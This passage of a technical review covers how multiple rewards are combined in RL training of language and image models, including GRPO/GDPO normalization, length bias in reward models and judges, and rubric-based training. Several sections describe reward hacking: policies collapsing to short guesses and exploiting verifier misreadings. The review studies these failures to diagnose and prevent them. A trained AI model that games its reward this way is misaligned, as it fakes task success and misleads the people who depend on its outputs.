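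GDPO helps less consistently with three rewards. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model to write programs that passed tests and stayed within the length limit, then added a reward for running without errors. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the share of programs with errors fell from 14.1% to 3.9% under GRPO and from 13.2% to 2.5% under GDPO. Overlong responses became more common on three of four benchmarks under GRPO and on two under GDPO.

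### Removing the standard deviation

Not dividing by the standard deviation seems like a simpler fix. In the two-rollout example, totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. Liu and colleagues tested this on tool calling, where a model must request the right function from other software. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3.

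Removing the standard deviation from GRPO eliminated correct formatting. Qwen2.5-1.5B used the right format in 4.7% of its outputs before training, 76.3% after GRPO, 80.7% after GDPO and 0% after GRPO without the standard deviation. Average accuracy without the standard deviation was 29.3%, slightly below standard GRPO's 30.2%. These figures are averages over five runs.

The unequal ranges are a likely reason. If half of a group passes the format check and nothing else differs, the advantages are only ±0.5, while differences in correctness can produce advantages several times larger. Dividing by the standard deviation puts both groups on the same scale. An experimenter who plans to drop this division should first put the rewards on similar scales, especially if one of them is a file size in kilobytes.

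### Length penalties that end in very short answers

A small penalty can take over even when correctness is worth much more. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, trained language models on mathematics problems. For comparison with their own method, they ran GRPO with the reward

r = correctness − 0.2 · L/3072

Here L is the response length in tokens. The penalty is 0.2 at the maximum length, so any correct answer scores at least 0.8 and no wrong answer scores above 0. The policy still collapsed to very short outputs and performed poorly.

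Normalizing rewards within groups could explain this. If every rollout on a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only by the small length penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of those differences, so the advantages are the same as if length were the only reward. Hard problems therefore train the model to end its attempts early, and making the penalty smaller does not weaken this effect.

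Parmas and colleagues' method sorts the rollouts and gives each rank its own weight. They applied the correctness reward to the best two of every four rollouts and the length penalty to the longest two. This removed extremely long responses and kept the success rate close to that of a run without the penalty. They also note that models tend to write more when they are wrong, so a penalty on the longest rollouts falls mostly on failures.

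### Multi-reward hacking

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of collapse with a stricter limit. They used one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for responses under 200 tokens. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training reward | pass@4 | Mean tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
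| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Equal sum, no standard deviation | 0.212 | 9 | 19.6% |
| Separate normalization | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Reward only if correct and short | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Short counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

In five of the runs, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only a nine-token guess. The pass@4 for these runs is barely higher than the success rate of a single answer, so the four guesses must nearly always have been the same.

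Separate normalization had helped with the 4,000-token limit but made no difference with the 200-token limit. This may be partly because Li and colleagues tested an earlier form of it without GDPO's final batch step, but the tighter limit probably matters more. Many correct solutions fit into 4,000 tokens but few fit into 200, so the rewards conflicted much more often under the tighter limit.

With equal weights, the summed reward may favour guessing. The guessing policy was always short and right 20.7% of the time, so it earned about 1.21 per answer. A policy that solved half the problems would have to keep more than 70% of its responses under 200 tokens to earn more. If guessing is the best available policy under this objective, changing the normalization will not fix the problem.

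Reducing the weight on brevity removed this preference but did not prevent the collapse. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, with weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, a policy trained only on correctness would receive a reward of about 0.28, compared with about 0.24 for one that mostly guesses. Responses still averaged 40 tokens at the end of training. Li and colleagues attribute this to prompts on which no rollout is correct. Only the brevity reward varies on those prompts, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight.

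After any collapse, the experimenter can calculate the total reward that each single-reward policy would have earned in the joint run. If the collapsed policy earns more than any of them, the first thing to investigate is the objective; otherwise, it is the training process.

Li and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, a policy trained on both rewards ends up pursuing the easier one. The policy chooses between an easy behaviour, which always earns the easy reward, and a hard one aimed at correctness. Suppose 10% of outputs earn both rewards under either behaviour, and the hard behaviour earns the correctness reward in 90% of the remaining cases. The average total reward is then 1.10 for the easy behaviour and 1.01 for the hard one. In a simulation that started with 45% of the probability on the hard behaviour and 5% on the easy one, the hard one became more likely at first,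 but the easy one eventually replaced it. The proof assumes that neither behaviour can learn to earn both rewards more often, which a real policy might do.

A second set of runs rewarded any negative final answer, which was almost incompatible with correctness because only about 5% of the problems had a negative solution. When the two rewards were weighted equally, nearly all answers became negative and pass@4 fell to 0.041 on the larger model. Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers prevented this on the larger model but not on the smaller one, which eventually collapsed in the same way at every negative-answer weight from 0.1 to 0.5. A weight that is safe for one model may therefore fail for another, and a short run may end before the failure appears.

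### Paying the easy reward only for correct answers

The run that avoided the bare guess used what Li and colleagues call trust-anchored gating. With its usual setting, the reward is

R = correct · (1 + short)/2

A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. Liu and colleagues' conditioned length reward, added to correctness, gives 0, 1 and 2 for the same answers. GRPO's normalization removes this factor of two, making the two teams' rewards equivalent.

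Rewarding long correct answers was essential in this setting. When Li and colleagues rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, the policy collapsed to guessing, because full solutions were rarely short enough to be rewarded and bare guesses were sometimes right.

On programming problems, however, requiring both can work. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to write programs that were correct and fast. The table shows one of the paper's two main settings, in which the program's speed has to compare well with that of human solutions.

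| Reward | Correct programs | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, with the same improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus speed | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Full reward only if correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |

Adding the two rewards gave partial credit to fast but wrong programs, which lowered correctness by about 11 points. Rewarding only programs that were both correct and fast preserved correctness and produced more fast programs. This stricter rule probably worked because a guessed program almost never passes the tests, whereas a guessed number was right about a fifth of the time in the mathematics runs. The programming runs also left out the standard deviation when scaling rewards and did not show the failure seen in tool calling, but they had only one combined reward to scale.

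A conditioned reward can also be graded. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, compare each correct response with the shortest and longest correct responses to the same question:

r = δ + α(1 − δ) · (L_max − L)/(L_max − L_min)

Wrong answers earn 0. With α = 1 and δ = 0.2, correct responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens earn 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. The reward therefore doesn't penalize difficult questions for needing longer solutions than easy ones. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model became 4.6% more accurate, and its responses became 46.3% shorter. The reward may not explain all of this improvement, because the method also trains on reasoning that the researchers deliberately cut short.

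All these schemes require the experimenter to choose which reward comes first. Li and colleagues propose choosing it automatically by training on each reward alone for 300 steps and picking the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. In their mathematics runs, the other rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times further than correctness did. However, the test could also select a reward that almost every output already earns, such as a format check, because training on it would barely move the policy. An experimenter who knows which reward matters most does not need the test, though the separate runs are still useful as controls.

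### Giving less weight to rewards that are nearly full

A nearly full reward can still dominate individual updates. If 15 of 16 responses are within the length limit, separate normalization gives the remaining one a length advantage of −3.75. If half of the same group is correct, each wrong answer gets only −0.97 for correctness. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce this effect by multiplying each reward's weight by

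(1 − s)^γ

where s is the average reward in the batch as a fraction of its possible range. Suppose the length reward is 95% full, correctness is at 40%, and γ is 0.75. The factors are 0.11 and 0.68, so length counts for about a sixth as much as correctness if the original weights were equal. At γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a length reward that declined between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. SAW is another method that adjusts the weights during training. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics benchmarks, followed by its standard deviation across two or three training seeds.

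| Training | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| Saturation-aware weighting | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

GRPO and the saturation-aware method produced responses of similar length but differed by almost 17 points in accuracy, so how the rewards were combined clearly mattered. The saturation-aware method's advantage over SAW is much less certain because it is only slightly larger than the variation between seeds. GDPO's responses were much shorter, which may account for some of its lower accuracy.

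In other runs, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but produced more overlong responses in 10. Each of those results comes from a single training run. The method does not protect a reward once it has reduced that reward's weight, and it works poorly if a reward's nominal range is far from what the policy can achieve. With file size, for example, only a blank image comes close to the minimum, so the formula would keep pushing for smaller files long after the useful savings were gone.

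### Combining rewards for images

Few studies of image models combine programmatic rewards, and none seems to have trained on file size, object count and aesthetic quality together. Black and colleagues treated file size and aesthetic quality as separate tasks, and Clark and colleagues trained on JPEG compressibility and object detection one at a time. One exception is a run by Tighkhorshid and colleagues that added a JPEG penalty to another reward.

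Some studies track a second reward without training on it. In *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026), a baseline that learned from preferred and rejected images reached slightly higher compressibility than the paper's own method but lost much more aesthetic quality. This comparison can reveal damage from training on one reward, but not how two rewards interact in training. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) comes closer to testing that interaction. Its experiments cover seven rewards, including compressibility, and add CLIPScore as a regularizing term to keep images consistent with their prompts.

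There is more work on combining learned rewards. Clark and colleagues trained an image model on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 (another model of human preferences) and the aesthetic predictor, with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05. The three gradients differed greatly in size, so they chose these weights by looking at samples from a few settings. The weights are therefore a poor measure of each reward's influence on the result. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) normalizes each reward separately for image models, as GDPO does for text, and describes itself as the first study of several rewards with Flow-GRPO.

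Clark and colleagues also combined rewards after training. They trained one set of LoRA weights for PickScore and another for HPSv2, then added both to the original weights W₀ of each layer:

W = W₀ + α · B₁A₁ + β · B₂A₂

Here B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ are the two sets of LoRA weights, and α and β set their strength. The images combined the styles of both models and changed smoothly with α and β, so an experimenter can try many values of them after only two training runs. If some mixture does well on both rewards where joint training failed, the rewards must be at least partly compatible, and the failure came from the joint training.

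A poor score from a model made by averaging weights is weak evidence that two rewards conflict, because averaging can make them look less compatible than they are. *Diffusion Blend* combined a model trained for small JPEG files with one trained for aesthetic quality, and compared its method of blending models during image generation with averaging their weights. Blending earned a higher weighted reward at every setting tested.

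A study of object counts and file size needs at least four runs as controls: one on each reward alone, one on their sum, and one with each reward normalized separately. A fifth run could reward small files only when the count is right, but the usual file-size reward would have to be changed because it can make a correct picture score lower than a wrong one. If the reward is minus the size in units of 100 kilobytes, a correct picture of 120 kilobytes gets 1 for the count and −1.2 for its size, a total of −0.2, while a picture with the wrong number of objects gets 0. Subtracting the file size from a fixed maximum keeps the reward positive, so every correct picture scores higher than every wrong one.

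## Length: comparing an exact reward with learned preference rewards

Researchers have compared an exact reward with a learned one most directly for length. People comparing two answers tend to pick the longer one, so a reward model trained on their choices may learn to score length along with quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the benefit of preference training comes from length, and whether a token count could replace the reward model.

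### Longer answers under a learned reward

Singhal and colleagues started from fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, an open language model, and used three sets of preferences. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open questions, made by human annotators. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, where upvotes determine the preferred answer. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies written by a language model, which was instructed to be unhelpful in some of them. For each set, they trained a reward model and then used it to train a policy with PPO for 150 to 200 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.04.

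To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward rose within each bucket. The average of these increases, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, is the gain at equal length. Suppose short answers earn 0 and long ones earn 1, and training increases the share of long answers from 20% to 80% while raising every score by 0.1. The average reward rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, but the gain at equal length is 0.1, or 14% of the total increase.

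| Dataset | Mean tokens before and after | Reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The 2% for WebGPT is somewhat unreliable because the lengths of answers before and after training overlapped little. With a KL coefficient of 0.12, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. Stack's share may be higher partly because a 256-token limit left its answers little room to grow.

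The buckets also don't separate padding from content. If a longer answer gets a higher reward because it explains more, the analysis still counts the gain as an effect of length.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula:

r = 1 − |len/L − 1|

Here len is the number of tokens in the answer and L is the target length, which is 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. With a target of 156, a 100-token answer earns a reward of 0.64 and a 156-token answer earns 1, whether or not they address the question.

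Twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared each trained policy's responses with the starting model's on 500 test prompts. The table gives win rates over the starting model, with the mean number of tokens in brackets.

| Policy | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| Length only | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
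| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the results do not show a clear difference between the first two rows. By this measure, the reward models were no more useful than a token count.

The last two rows are controls. One picks the longest of eight samples from the starting model, without any training. On WebGPT and RLCD, this produced longer answers than the length-trained policy did, but the judges did not prefer them to ordinary ones. The other control removes the KL penalty from training, which also made the answers longer but eliminated most of the improvement. On Stack, however, both controls did about as well as training with the penalty, so longer answers from the starting model could explain the whole effect there.

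On the other two datasets, the reference model must have contributed something, because the length formula contains no information about the question. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, which the reference model would rarely write, so the policy had to add description to reach the target.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The KL-regularized optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for answers of equal length, so it would write no better than the reference model at any given length. Either the longest of eight samples is often a rambling outlier that the target length would have excluded, or 200 steps of PPO produced a policy that differs from this optimum. For example, training might have made the policy less random, which can improve sampled answers under almost any reward. A run with a random reward and the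 same KL penalty would help test this.

### What the matching win rates leave open

The simulated judges may favour length. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced them, reports that they preferred the longer output 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people. The judges therefore reproduced the human tendency, but these figures do not show whether that tendency is a mistake. If the judges had simply rewarded length, the longest of eight samples should have beaten the length-trained policy's shorter answers on WebGPT, but it did not.

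The win rates also do not show that the two rewards taught the same behaviour. On WebGPT, the learned reward produced answers almost twice as long as the length formula did. Two policies can beat the same opponent equally often by winning on different questions, and the experiment did not compare the two directly with each other. In one published example, the starting model answered that a magnet would separate paper cups from plastic cups. After training on the learned reward, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added a long explanation. One example is weak evidence, but a reward that only counts tokens does not favour correct answers over wrong ones of the same length.

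Whether a preference for long answers is a bias depends on what the extra words contain. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 judge several versions of its own answers. Repeating an answer three times or filling it with broad, unrelated detail lowered its win rate below 50%. Answers written to be detailed beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues concluded that length affects such judges mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information. They also found that preference training without a reward model raised win rates less when the two answers had similar lengths.

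Even so, a judge's sensitivity to length can distort a comparison. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked one GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the first instruction and 64.3% with the second. They corrected for this by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts:

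P(win) = σ(m + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + q)

In this formula, m depends on the models, q depends on the instruction, and Δ is the difference in length, with standard deviation s. Setting Δ to zero gives the predicted win rate at equal length. The correction narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena website rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The corrected score can still be manipulated. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Dubois and colleagues also had to guard against developers deliberately cutting off answers to questions their model handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' short length and raise the model's corrected score to compensate.

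### How a small imbalance becomes a strong bias

The preference data favoured long answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer matches the recorded preference for 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

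Singhal and colleagues traced this to what the reward models could learn. For most training pairs, the difference between the two answers' scores stayed near zero over several passes through the data. The models' confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the longer answer was the wrong choice. Length was easy to learn and fitted a minority of pairs well, and those pairs had the most influence on the scores.

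The direction of the length bias comes from the data. The same team trained a reward model to recognize harmless answers, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because short refusals are rarely harmful. Training on this reward model did not make answers longer, although they eventually began to look strange.

### Interventions against length and their costs

The researchers tried to stop the growth in length at several points in the process. The table compares each resulting policy with ordinary PPO on the learned reward, again with mean tokens in brackets.

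| Intervention | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (230) | 50% (94) | 50% (257) |
| KL coefficient of 0.12 | 45% (120) | 43% (97) | 45% (250) |
| Rescaled reward | 49% (128) | 41% (82) | 46% (249) |
| Length penalty | Training failed | 44% (72) | Training failed |
| Long rollouts left out | 48% (127) | Training failed | Training failed |
| Preference data balanced by length | No result | 44% (82) | 57% (148) |
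| Mismatched answers added to the data | 49% (139) | 44% (112) | 58% (256) |

The first four interventions change the policy's training, and none improved on ordinary PPO. They often shortened the answers, but never to the length of the starting model's. On WebGPT, two of them roughly halved the length while barely lowering the win rate, so much of the additional text there had little effect on the judges' choices.

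Changing the preference data had more varied effects. Balancing the data removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. On WebGPT, this left a reward model that was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between the reward model's scores and length hardly fell. Balancing worked on Stack, where the policy's answers were shorter than the starting model's and the judges preferred them to the much longer answers from ordinary PPO. This is also good evidence that the judges did not simply choose the longer text.

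The last intervention added pairs in which an answer to the question is preferred over an answer to a different question. It halved the reward model's correlation with length on WebGPT without lowering its accuracy, but the policy's win rate improved only on Stack.

Correcting for length does not remove overoptimization either. Rafailov and colleagues added a length term to some of their direct-alignment runs, which use no separate reward model. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the correction may even have made the decline worse. The corrected model also did worse than the ordinary one at small divergences. They also found that length alone predicted the change in an answer's log-probability most accurately for the smallest model and for runs that stayed closest to the reference model. A weak or tightly constrained policy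 may therefore learn length first, and other exploitable features may remain after a correction removes it.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed such a shift during training. They subtracted a length penalty from the score of a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and used GRPO to train a model with 3 billion parameters. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Expressions of doubt take up words, and reward models tend to score them lower anyway, so they were probably easy to cut. Some of the lost accuracy might instead come from having less room to work out an answer,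 which the experiment did not test separately.

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change in these runs, so a developer who measured only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training and found that none of the publications reported enough to rule out such a shift.

### Reward models since 2023

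The bias toward longer answers has weakened in many reward models, and in some it has reversed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. They paired each wrong answer with a concise correct answer of about 170 words and, separately, with a wordy correct answer of about 480. An older model, based on DeBERTa, performed at chance when the correct answer was concise but chose it far more often when it was wordy. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

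Fein and colleagues' remedy changes the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a vector h. They subtract the average vector for concise answers from the average for wordy ones, scale the result to a unit vector p, and remove that direction:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

In a best-of-64 test on general instructions, this correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Even the uncorrected 0.10 is far below the 2023 figures of 0.55 to 0.72, although the prompts and policies were different.

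Other measurements are less favourable. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several methods of removing length bias, and the best still left a correlation of 0.468 on the RM-Bench benchmark. Results also depend on whether the correlation is calculated across all prompts or within each one. Lamparth and colleagues tested a correction that reduced the correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-n and GRPO, because both compare answers to the same prompt.

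A reward model that penalizes wordiness in a fixed test can still lengthen a policy's answers when used for training. Skywork-Reward-V2 was among the overcorrected models in the mathematics test. But when Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B on ordinary chat prompts, the average answer on the Arena-Hard benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*).

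They also tried multiplying the reward by a factor that depends on length:

r = R / (1 + α · len/mean length)

The mean is the average length of answers to the same prompt. With α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. Like the conditioned rewards for correctness and length, scaling the reward this way gives a bad answer little credit for being short. When Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty instead, the answers quickly shrank and the task reward fell at every strength they tried.

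| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| GRPO with rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 |

The rescaled run is the strongest evidence that the 2023 result does not describe current reward models in general. Its score rose by more than 15 points while the length hardly changed, so the policy must have learned something from this reward model other than to write more. Extra length can also do harm. Under ordinary GRPO, the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers on AlpacaEval grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. With rescaling, its score rose to 44.1.

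### Do current judges still prefer longer answers?

Those scores depend on language-model judges, and studies disagree on whether such judges still favour longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on pairs of answers from the benchmark MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. They note that they used only one set of judging instructions.

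In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge should have declared a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Norman and colleagues had tested all four of these models and found almost no correlation.

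Ordinary pairs of answers differ in many ways besides length, and those differences can hide a preference that appears when only the length changes. The expanded pairs are therefore the better test of whether padding an answer would raise its score, though 50 pairs is a small sample. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) also used rewritten answers and found that models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Length was one of the features on which language-model judges' choices differed most from people's.

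Formatting now affects many judges' preferences more than length does. In Soumik's tests, four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators who saw 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. A modern version of the 2023 experiment would therefore need to control for formatting as well as length.

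None of these newer studies trained a policy on length alone, so it is unknown how much of Qwen3-8B's improvement rewarding token count alone could reproduce. The comparison would take few resources, since the length-only run needs no reward model. An experimenter could train one policy on length and another on the learned reward, with the same starting model, prompts and KL penalty, and have people compare the two policies' responses directly at similar lengths.

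## Which findings carry over to learned preference rewards and which mislead

In 2023, models trained on a token count won about as many comparisons as models trained on a learned reward. By 2026, a newer learned reward could raise a model's scores while barely changing the length of its responses, so a result from one kind of reward may not apply to the other. A finding probably carries over if it follows from the training algorithm, which handles every reward the same way. It may mislead if it depends on how the reward goes wrong, because byte counters and reward models go wrong for different reasons.

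### Saturation and normalization

GRPO uses only the numerical score from a reward function, so if a byte counter and a reward model give the same four scores to the same four rollouts, the advantages and the update are identical. Saturation should therefore occur with any reward that produces ties, and so should the loss of information when GRPO adds several rewards before normalizing them.

Learned rewards rarely produce exact ties, because a reward model outputs a number with many decimals. Suppose it gives four almost equally good answers 3.001, 3.002, 3.003 and 3.004. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as a length reward would produce for four answers spaced 20 words apart. A policy trained on a reward model can therefore keep learning from differences that are mostly noise, whereas a saturated pass/fail run stops learning. For learned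 rewards, the spread of scores within each group is more useful to log than the share of groups with ties.

Judges that check a list of criteria fall between these cases. Ten equally weighted pass/fail criteria allow only eleven possible scores, so ties are common. In the access-rule experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the run with a language-model judge lost slightly more steps to ties than the runs with the exact reward. This is direct evidence that saturation carries over, although the judge only extracted the cited features and a program computed the score.

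The benefit of normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, should also carry over to reward models, though partly for a different reason. Different outputs often get the same total from two pass/fail rewards. This seldom happens with two reward models, but the one with the wider spread of scores can dominate the total. If their scores are independent and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 within a group, the first model accounts for more than 99% of the variance in the sum. Separate normalization corrects both problems, but the size of the improvement on pass/fail checks does not predict its size with reward models.

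### Exponential sharpening

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the odds between two outputs by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same rule for a simplified policy that chooses between a strategy that works and others that do not:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + ρ/β

Here ρ is the extra reward that the working strategy earns. With ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.04, a strategy that the reference model used 10% of the time ends at 94%. The derivation is the same whether a program or a neural network supplied the reward.

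In the same model, the speed of learning is proportional to [π(1 − π)]², where π is the current probability of the strategy. A strategy with a probability of 1% therefore initially spreads about 640 times more slowly than one with a probability of 50%. If a rare exploit is missing from a short run, it may not have had time to spread, whatever the source of the reward.

The same rule has different consequences for different rewards. An error in a reward model's score changes an output's odds exactly as much as a real quality difference of the same size would. Because a reward model rarely gives two outputs the same score, its target distribution tends to be narrow. File size also rarely produces ties, so it is a better stand-in here than a format check, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much variety the optimal policy keeps.

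The rule also describes only where an idealized run ends. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for answering 1 or 2, and nearly every ordinary run settled on a single number, which the rule alone does not explain. An experimenter can safely carry over the formula for the target but still has to measure how close training comes to it.

### The need for a held-out measure

A proxy reward can rise whether the policy is getting better or worse. Aouad and colleagues cite an earlier result that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is safe from reward hacking only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Few real proxies meet that condition, and checking it would require knowing the true reward.

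Much of the recent evidence comes from rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A language model called the verifier judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). For the held-out score, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics, and a criterion counted only if all three agreed.

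With the weak verifier, the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint, while the panel's score peaked around the middle of training. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with criteria written by doctors, the medical policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the stronger verifier, the score was still rising at the end of training.

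The practical lesson from exact rewards carries over completely here, but the precision does not. When the true reward is known, a program can score every rollout without error. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agrees with medical and science experts about as well as such experts agree with each other, but it may share some blind spots with the verifiers.

The team also found a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers per question, and compared each answer's log-probability per token with and without the rubric in the prompt. A small difference means that the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the criteria. This measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 in each of the four main runs, and its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's. It could help decide when to stop training, but it cannot reveal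 a flaw in the rubric.

### Errors that resemble good answers

A byte counter is as accurate on a blank image as on a photograph of a tiger. A learned reward has no such guarantee outside the kinds of output used to train or test it. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria, judged by the panel's majority. To see what happened under pressure, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had started to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the share of these new credits that all three panel models rejected:

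| Verifier and subject | At the first measurement | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

The 10.3% is a share of all criteria, so it cannot be compared with the 39%. The rise within a run is more important, because the verifier and the rubrics stayed the same and only the policy changed. An audit of the untrained model's answers would not have predicted this rise. The GPT-OSS-120B results also show that a learned verifier does not have to become less reliable as training continues.

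Many of the errors were ordinary misreadings. For example, a criterion might require an answer to name a drug and give its maximum dose, and the verifier would credit an answer that only named the drug. Such omissions made up about a third of the 53,447 cases that Mahmoud and colleagues classified. In about a fifth, the verifier accepted an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

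File size has no equivalent of these errors, although an experimenter can plant something similar. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a test environment that adds known biases to a language-model judge, to study how easily a policy discovers each bias, how much it can gain from the bias, and when the exploitation begins. CHERRL is a useful intermediate case because the judge reads text, as a learned reward does, and the experimenter knows the added biases, though not the judge's other flaws.

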